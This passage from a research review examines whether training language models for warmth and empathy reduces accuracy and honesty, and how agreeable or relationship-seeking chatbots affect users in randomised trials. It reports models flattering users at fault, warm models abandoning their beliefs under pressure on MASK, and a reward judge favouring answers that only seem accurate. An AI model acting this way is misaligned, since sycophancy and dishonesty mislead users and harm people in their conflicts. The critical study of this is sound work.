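In the third check, which matters most for the later dispute, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The damage to the warm models must therefore have come from something about the warm replies, rather than from training on these conversations by itself.

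According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm versions. The same model therefore rewrote the factual content of both sets, which makes the comparison fairer than one between rewritten and untouched replies. The comparison is still imperfect, because the cold GPT-4o's training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate than the warm one's. Concise, direct replies also differ from friendly ones in more than warmth, as the researchers acknowledge. And they trained no cold version of Llama 8B or of Mistral Small, which had one of the two largest losses in accuracy.

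The fourth check replaced warmth training with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, asking the model to be warm. The *Nature* paper reports similar but weaker and less consistent losses in accuracy. In the preprint's figures, the prompt lowered Qwen 32B's average accuracy in all 18 types of message, by between 2 and 12 points. It raised Llama 70B's accuracy in 15 of the 18, and the largest loss in the other three was under 4 points. For Llama 70B, then, a warm manner was mostly compatible with accuracy, and warmth training reduced accuracy in a way that the prompt alone did not.

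Refusal rates are another possible confound. Refusals didn't count as errors except on Disinfo, where they counted as correct. Llama 70B refused 633 of about 14,000 MedQA questions before warmth training and only 50 afterwards, so the warm version was graded on some questions that the original had refused. This may have inflated the rise in medical errors for the two Llama models. It can't explain the large accuracy losses in Mistral Small and Qwen, which refused slightly more MedQA questions after training.

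Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will have this effect. Commercial developers may train their models more carefully, and people may seldom combine a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question in one message. On the other hand, the training conversations were ordinary, and companion apps may use far more emotional data. The tests didn't cover subjective advice, although the researchers found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily there as well. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Even so, they describe the results as reflecting "genuine trade-offs", which is a stronger claim than one method of fine-tuning can support.

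### The same kind of data without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues added models trained on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT replies, a control that the first study lacked. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and prepared three versions.

- The no-tone version keeps the original replies.
- The warm version uses the warm persona from Ibrahim and colleagues throughout.
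- The adaptive version varies the tone with the kind of request. Replies are direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user is wrong, professional for medical, legal or safety matters, and warm for emotional ones.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on each, and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The table gives scores out of 100 on the three question sets that both studies used and on MASK, an honesty test. MASK finds out what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, for instance when a user asks for an article arguing that the moon landings were faked.

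| Model and test | Before | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Llama, MASK | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| Qwen3, MASK | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
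| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, MASK | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 |

Across the nine results for factual questions, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after no-tone training, 5.9 after warm training and 5.8 after adaptive training. The drop after no-tone training shows that training on ShareGPT was enough to cause the loss. Someone who compared only the original and warm models might have blamed warmth, since the loss between them was close to the one in *Nature*.

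The results on the other benchmarks are similar. Excluding CounselBench, which tests empathy, there are 30 comparisons between a warm model and its no-tone counterpart. The warm model scored higher in 16, lower in 11 and the same in three.

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, because ShareGPT contains long conversations on every subject while the tests mostly ask single questions with short answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The original replies could also have done harm because they were poor. They were written by versions of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, whereas Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 are newer models that normally reason at length before they answer. Training them to imitate older, quicker replies could make them worse at almost any test, and DeepSeek's score on GSM8K did fall from 82 to 55 after no-tone training.

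### Why one control did harm and the other didn't

Training on replies rewritten to sound cold did not reduce accuracy in the first study, but training on unaltered replies did in the second. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
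| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models with a control | Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| Control replies | Rewritten by GPT-4o in a cold style | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Warm replies | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by an unnamed model |
| Marking of factual questions | Free text, marked by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |

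Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total as the first study used, and at twice the learning rate, which makes training more likely to weaken abilities the models already had. Their models were also smaller, and in the first study only the smallest model's MMLU score fell much. No model had a control in both experiments.

Which model rewrote the replies may matter most. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies. In the second, the no-tone replies are old ChatGPT text, and the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the warm and adaptive ones. If it was a stronger model such as GPT-4o, the rewriting could have made the replies clearer or corrected some mistakes. This could have hidden a real loss of accuracy from warmth, making the warm and no-tone models look equally inaccurate. A fourth version, in which the same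 model rewrote the replies in a neutral tone, would have controlled for the effect of rewriting.

The studies also mark answers in different ways, which could affect warm and neutral models unequally. Exact match can penalise a correct answer in a chatty sentence, and format requirements can hide a model's ability. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the GSM8K problems for Ibrahim and colleagues, who let it write out its working, but only 39% for Shi and colleagues, whose published example of a mathematics prompt asks for just the final number in a fixed format. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) avoided multiple-choice tests because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the format.

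Distribution shift can't fully explain the first study's result. The warm and cold models were trained on the same conversations, and the open ones had identical training settings, so a mismatch between those conversations and the tests should have hurt both. However, the errors might come from training on an unusual style rather than from warmth itself, since effusive replies to questions about code are further from a model's usual style than concise ones. Replies written as legal prose or Victorian letters would be a useful comparison, because they are just as unusual without being warm.

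The second study's control still weakens the general claim, because it shows that comparing a model's accuracy before and after warmth training gives little evidence about the effect of warmth without a matched control. The first study has such a control for three of its five models, and for those three there is good evidence that the warm style harmed accuracy.

### Warmth from instructions alone

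Distribution shift comes from training, so changing only a model's instructions can't cause it. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B with eight system prompts, ranging from a plain one to Ibrahim and colleagues' warm persona.

The warm persona lowered Llama's scores from 74 to 58 on TruthfulQA, from 55 to 43 on MedQA and from 43 to 22 on a test of medical reasoning. But it raised Llama's GSM8K score from 39 to 65, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the long, detailed prompt helping the model organise its reasoning. The persona lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores from 92 to 85 on GSM8K and from 73 to 62 on TriviaQA, but barely changed its TruthfulQA score.

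These losses are hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's abstract that warmth is not the root cause. But they don't show that warmth alone is to blame, because the plain prompt told the models to focus on accuracy and the warm persona didn't. An "accuracy first" prompt that still allowed warmth avoided most of the losses. With it, Llama scored 80 on TruthfulQA and 59 on MedQA, both higher than with the plain prompt. Its empathy rating on CounselBench rose from 3.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.7 for the warm persona.

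When a prompt asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, GPT-4o-mini kept its accuracy but became less empathetic than with the plain prompt, even on counselling questions. Shi and colleagues think the model followed the instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth too literally.

### Training data that resembles the tests

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples to match the tests more closely. It covers mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, users' mistaken claims and mental-health questions. GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers, one in the warm persona throughout and the other in the adaptive tone. The researchers did not include a no-tone version. The table shows the average score on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, followed by the score on MASK.

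| Model | Factual: before | Factual: warm | Factual: adaptive | MASK: before | MASK: warm | MASK: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.3 | 62.7 | 60.7 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Warm training now lowered scores on the factual questions by at most one point, and the warm models did as well as the adaptive ones or better. This is the study's best evidence that a model can learn a warm manner without losing factual accuracy.

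However, the subjects, the number of examples and the author of the answers all changed together. The training data also included practice questions for GSM8K, LogiQA and MedQA, which would help to preserve those scores. But the factual results held up on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, for which the models had no practice questions, so familiarity with the tests doesn't fully explain the results.

Warm training did, however, lower scores on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points in all three models, leaving each below its adaptive counterpart. The adaptive models also scored higher on MASK in the ShareGPT experiment. The smallest of these gaps, 3 points, amounts to only about four of the 125 items used here, but the adaptive models scored higher in all six comparisons. The same author wrote both sets of answers in the second experiment, so a stronger rewriter can't explain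 the difference there.

Warmth therefore still seems to matter, but the comparison doesn't show how. The adaptive models were trained to correct users firmly. That may have made them more honest, rather than just preventing warmth from making them less honest. A no-tone version of this dataset would have helped to separate these explanations. MASK also counts a model as dishonest if it writes a requested persuasive article that contradicts its beliefs, so a lower score may partly mean that warm models follow instructions more readily.

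Adaptive training often reduced empathy. In the ShareGPT experiment, it lowered the CounselBench score in all three models, while warm training raised it in all three. With the smaller dataset, adaptive training raised the score by 0.10 points on Llama and 0.03 on DeepSeek, but lowered it by 0.26 on Qwen3. The abstract's claim that adaptive tone improves both empathy and reliability fits only some of these results. Shi and colleagues also used six empathy evaluators to compare versions of the three models trained on the smaller dataset, and the warm version ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons. Adapting tone to the request is a sensible aim, but these models learned to be restrained more successfully than they learned to be sympathetic.

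The study provides little evidence about sycophancy. Its test uses opinion questions on philosophy, politics and language research, and counts a model as sycophantic if it picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. Before training, the three models resisted the user's view only 3.7 to 6.4% of the time. They could hardly get worse, so the test couldn't have detected the harm that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. The improvements look larger than they are because the paper's tables multiply these scores by ten. The best result in the training experiments was a rise from 3.7 to 9.6%, which left Llama siding with the user more than 90% of the time.

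### Factual questions in an emotional message

To see how emotion affects accuracy, Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT from 1,664 questions in ten of their benchmarks. They placed a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question, which produced 13,312 versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before training and after warm or adaptive training on the smaller dataset.

The earlier finding was that emotion widens the gap between warm and original models by 1.4 points on average. On the three shared question sets in EMOFACT, emotional wording lowered the warm models' accuracy by about one point more than the originals'. The two figures are close, but with 200 questions per set and two models, a one-point difference could easily be chance. EMOFACT neither confirms nor contradicts the much larger effect of sadness that the first study found in some models.

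Adding emotion to the prompt had clearer effects, which didn't depend on warmth training. The untrained Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29, partly because it sometimes answered an emotional medical question by referring the person to crisis support. Here reassurance displaced help, and both kinds of training reduced this. Scores on MASK rose by 5 to 24 points in all six versions of the models, and rose more when the emotional sentence came last. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes a model more careful. Another possible explanation is that a request for a hoax article that ends in despair is a very odd message, and a model may respond to the despair instead of writing the article.

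Many of the messages are unnatural in this way. In one, the writer asks for the average of three typing speeds and then says they are drowning in despair. Someone in real distress would be more likely to ask about something connected with that distress, and a good reply would have to use the connection.

### An empathy reward and its side effects

Shi and colleagues also reran PERM's training method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used PERM's published code and data but a different judge model, GLM-4-9B, to supply the reward. They then compared the result with the original on all 11 benchmarks.

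| Test | Before | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (CounselBench, 1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 35 | 29 |
| Honesty (MASK) | 26 | 20 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 77 | 77 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 87 | 87 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 61 | 63 |

Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. Mathematics and resistance to misconceptions didn't change, and medical knowledge improved slightly. The fall in honesty is consistent with the results of SFT on the smaller dataset, where warm training also lowered the MASK honesty score but left most other scores unchanged.

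The reward included a quality term that mentions accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to compare replies with, so it could reward a reply that only seemed accurate.

These results come from a single run on one model, so another run could easily differ. The six-point change on MASK amounts to only seven or eight items. The fall on TriviaQA involves about 30 questions and is less likely to be chance, though a model that has learned to give longer answers may lose marks for wording when the test requires an exact match. The experiment also had no control model trained on the same prompts with a reward unrelated to empathy. Shi and colleagues criticise earlier work on SFT for lacking this control.

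### Knowing the answer and standing by it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating knowledge and honesty under pressure as one ability. For knowledge, the evidence doesn't support a fixed trade-off. Warm training on the task-aligned data barely reduced accuracy on factual questions, and the warm prompt usually made Llama 70B more accurate. The losses in the *Nature* study are real for the models and method it used, and its cold control links them to the warm style in three models. They look like a risk of training a model to respond as a devoted friend would to every message, including requests for code, which is only one way to train for warmth.

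The evidence that training for warmth does harm is stronger when the model has to stand by its answer. Warmth training raised error rates in general, and raised them more when a user stated a false belief. Warm models scored lower than adaptive models on MASK in every comparison, and the one RL run for empathy also lowered honesty. None of these results is conclusive alone, but they come from different models and training methods.

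Some evidence suggests that warmth and sycophancy are also linked inside models. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) changed Llama 2 7B's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, without any training. Adding warmth left its sycophancy score about the same (84.5, from 85.0), but that score already had little room to rise. Reducing sycophancy to 46.0 cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. When they mathematically separated the internal directions for the two traits and steered for less sycophancy and more warmth together, warmth recovered to about 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. The separation removed only part of the link, at least in this old, small model.

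A link between warmth and inaccuracy needn't be permanent, because training can teach warmth and accuracy together. Cheung and Yang found that ordinary warmth training often made models easier to persuade to give harmful answers, while training on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users made them harder to persuade without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues' combined prompt had a similar effect through instructions alone. In both cases the model had examples or instructions for being kind to someone while refusing to agree with them. The ShareGPT rewrites taught only kindness, mostly in conversations with nothing to disagree about.

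## Trials with people: what empathetic and agreeable models do to their users

Most of the evidence so far concerns the content, accuracy and ratings of models' replies. But a reply can score well without helping its reader. To find out how models affect their users, researchers have to randomly assign people to different models and measure the effects on them. Trials from 2025 and 2026 have measured outcomes ranging from users' mood minutes later to their loneliness after a month, and these outcomes often moved in different directions.

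### Setting the dose of friendliness

In the most detailed of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the model was. At the high end, it joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have had human experiences, and signalled a personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was formal and impersonal. Relationship-seeking isn't the same as empathy, since a model can show that it understands someone without claiming to have had human experiences.

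A prompt could produce the same styles, but users can override it. In simulated tests, a user asked the model halfway through to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Prompted models then moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the trial's model, controlled with a steering vector, moved by less than a quarter of a point.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

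new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose. In a toy model with only two activations, (2.0, −1.0), and a vector of (0.4, 0.6), a dose of 0.5 gives (2.2, −0.7) and a dose of −1 gives (1.6, −1.6). Later layers take the altered activations as input, so the style of the reply changes although the model's weights stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues learned the vector v from nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, using a method related to DPO. Training adjusted v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to the other, and subtracting it did the reverse. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with about 400 people on each. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered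 model at a dose of 0.28.

The researchers also assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and half to debate UK policy. Separately, half had a model that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most results.

The vector also affected sycophancy, which rose steadily with the dose, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Scores on most benchmarks stayed within 2 to 5% of normal at the trial's doses. The trial used a narrower range, but participants with friendlier models probably also had more agreeable ones, so its results can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being agreed with.

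### Liking faded and attachment grew

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (a dose above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (a dose below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100, and the first three rows are averages over the month.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
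| The model was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

In the first session, the relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendly models and partly because they came to like the formal ones. A relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while a dose of 1 put some people off.

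Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about two points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. But people felt less understood each week, and this feeling also declined faster with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking and wanting, since people can keep wanting something they enjoy less.

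They also looked for this pattern in individuals and found that about 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the model less. They estimate one extra such person for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

Those numbers are less alarming than they look, because they depend on one weekly question about sadness and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. People can be sorry that a pleasant routine is ending without being dependent on it. A behavioural test also gave less clear results than the questionnaires. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did, but those with relationship-seeking models weren't significantly more likely to do so overall. Many people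 with the coldest model said goodbye too, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other doses.

### Wellbeing stayed the same

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores normally vary.

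Relationship-seeking models made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04 SD, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect. Conversations with the friendlier models left people in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 points out of 100, but that advantage shrank over the month.

The topic mattered a little more. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 SD). To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. Compared with them, people who talked about their feelings were no better or worse off, and those who debated policy were slightly better off. The team didn't assign people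 to the two studies at random, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The study found no difference in wellbeing between people who used friendly models and people who used formal ones, but chatbots in general could still have an effect. The participants were ordinary adults paid to take part. Someone who is very lonely and looking for a companion might gain or lose more from a friendly model, and an average over the whole population could hide either effect.

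A four-week trial of ChatGPT found small effects that are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice for at least five minutes a day, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to OpenAI's paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

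Compared with text users who spent the same time chatting, users of the engaging voice finished less lonely (a coefficient of −0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.11 on a 1-to-5 scale). But the engaging voice got people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and people who chatted for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Adjusting for time removes any effect the voice had through longer chats, so the coefficients don't show whether an engaging voice lowers dependence overall.

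Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People assigned to talk about personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could choose what to talk about. Assigning people to talk about themselves did not make them feel better than the alternative in either trial.

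### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines what a model tells people about their own behaviour, whereas the trials above examined how a model talks to people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

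The headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be a difference in percentage points averaged over three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, the models' approval rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. It was 51% on the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design, and 47% on descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. Models often took no clear position, and the rates leave those replies out. For a typical model, the rate on requests for advice covers only about 885 of 3,027 replies.

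Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving model over eight turns. The table gives the effect of approval on scales from 1 to 7.

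| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposedly human or AI reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply from the model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. But participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice.

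The first experiment also varied the style of the replies, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. The damage came from the approval itself, so making a sycophantic model sound colder would probably not prevent it.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between approving and disapproving models, and some of that difference may come from disapproving models making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, and for them a model that urged an apology gave the worse advice. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation, so they don't show whether any friendships ended as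 a result.

### Why preferences make a poor reward here

An earlier experiment showed how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a model's usual behaviour. Cheng and colleagues add evidence that the preferred reply can leave people worse off, which makes the problem harder to fix.

Developers can correct for noisy ratings by collecting more of them or training a better reward model, but neither would help here, because the ratings accurately record what people liked. A more accurate reward model would predict those preferences better and so more reliably reward responses that people approve of.

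Users rate a reply before they know its consequences, and the reply has already influenced their judgment. If a chatbot has just convinced someone that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel, they will tend to find it perceptive. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". The ratings also leave out the view of the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology.

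In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated friendlier models 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Friendliness had no measured benefit for emotional health after a month. How much a developer rewards friendliness would therefore depend on which outcome they measure and when. Most preference data comes from single conversations, when the appeal of a friendly model is greatest.

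Participants in that trial found the relationship-seeking models more engaging but never noticeably more helpful, so asking users to rate helpfulness rather than enjoyment may reward charm a little less. It is unlikely to stop sycophancy, though, because people who receive approval also tend to think they have received good advice.

### The same words under another name

Users normally know they are talking to software, which changes how its sympathy feels. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed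 human had used AI.

The label mattered most for replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies focused on understanding almost the same under either label. This distinction is reasonable, since software can identify why someone is upset but has a weaker claim to share the feeling.

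*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that the label had a fairly small effect on perceived empathy, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27). Advice from a doctor who had supposedly used AI did no better than advice from AI alone. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which.

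People may still prefer to go to a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply, and always told them the true source. Across four studies with 691 people, participants chose a human 57 to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose as more empathetic than the human ones. On a seven-point scale, the AI advantage was 0.83 when students had written the human replies, but only 0.18 when the researchers used a selection of especially good ones, and 0.26 in the fourth study, where people described events from their own lives.

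The preference for humans is modest, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The ratings need some care because people rated only the replies they had asked for, so they may have taken different problems to the AI or expected less of it. The humans were also strangers, and Wenger and colleagues point out that a friend's sympathy might compare quite differently.

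Rewarding a model for better wording cannot remove the label effect, because the wording was the same whatever the label. Blind ratings, which many benchmarks use, therefore probably overstate how much a user will feel cared for.

In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their view of the conflict just as much. Labelling sycophantic replies as AI-written may therefore make them somewhat less comforting without protecting users from their influence.

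### Where supportive chatbots helped

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI than from a human, and this improved their wellbeing. The result held in both real and imagined conversations. Participants also expected little empathy from an AI, so it exceeded their expectations more easily.

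This is consistent with the label studies, because a person can find a chatbot's sympathy less meaningful than a human's and still feel better for having talked without embarrassment. But Raveendhran and Foulk measured wellbeing right after the conversation, and the human supporters were coworkers or strangers. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, conversations lifted mood but didn't lead to better health over the month. Expectations may also rise as people get used to chatbots.

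Chatbots designed as treatment have a better record over weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a gloomy thought or planning a rewarding activity. Depression consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomised trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information (d ≈ 0.44). This moderate effect is far larger than any change in wellbeing from making a chatbot friendlier, but the trial doesn't show how much of it came from Woebot's manner and how much from the exercises.

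The evidence that conversational agents reduce loneliness depends heavily on whether studies include a comparison group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pools studies that tested older people before and after they used an agent. Loneliness fell at least slightly in all ten studies that measured it, but such studies can't show what would have happened without the agent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials of chatbots and robots, with 190 people in total. The average effect favoured the agents (g = −0.67), but the confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, which is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

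A model can also help people support each other. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people comfort a chatbot that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Between conversations, some participants received personal feedback from an AI coach. About 22% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched short training videos and 3% of those who got no help. The coached participants asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice.

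A judge model scored the conversations, though human raters in a follow-up experiment tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The researchers tested people only within the same session and only with chatbots as partners. Future work could test whether participants' friends notice an improvement a month later, which would be some evidence against the prediction that empathic AI will make people less kind to one another.

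### What to train on, and how long to wait

Improved wellbeing is the obvious goal for a supportive model, but it makes an impractical reward. RL needs a score for each of many thousands of replies, while wellbeing changes slowly and for many reasons unrelated to a chatbot. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For an effect of 0.1 SD, each group needs about 1,570 people, and for 0.05 SD about 6,270. Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces these numbers, but a developer still couldn't run such a trial for every update.

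A trial can, however, compare a few finished models, or a few settings of one model. Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, compared five doses. A friendlier manner didn't improve wellbeing and did increase attachment, so a developer with those results would have little reason to choose the most engaging dose. Developers could use the same approach to set the weight on an empathy score, which they now mostly choose using benchmarks.

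The score for individual replies then has to predict a good outcome later. For advice about conflicts, one candidate is whether the reply considers the other person's perspective, which the sycophantic replies in the *Science* study were less likely to do. But a model rewarded for this might learn to add one perfunctory sentence about the other person, so researchers would need to check in a new trial that the trained model's users resolve more of their conflicts.

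Outcomes that take days or weeks to appear could be useful for this. A developer could ask users a week later whether they had the difficult conversation, and how it went. This is better than asking whether the advice was good, since someone who still believes they were right will approve of the advice. With consent, researchers could also ask the other person. Users who reply to the follow-up may differ from those who don't, which is one more reason to compare randomly assigned models.

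Users' attachment is a poor training target, whether the aim is to increase it or reduce it. Rewarding attachment would encourage dependence, but a model trained to minimise it might turn people away when they need support, and the coldest model in the trial left the most people upset after the goodbye. Attachment is more useful as a warning sign, particularly when it grows without any improvement in wellbeing.

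Four weeks was long enough for much of the novelty of a friendly model to wear off, but it is probably too short to show whether the model gradually takes the place of friends, or whether people miss it for long once it is gone. A better trial would last several months, follow people after their access ended, and include a group with no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with suitable groups, which assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing all three groups lets researchers separate the benefit of a particular design from the benefit of having any chatbot to talk to.

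## Evidence from deployed chatbots

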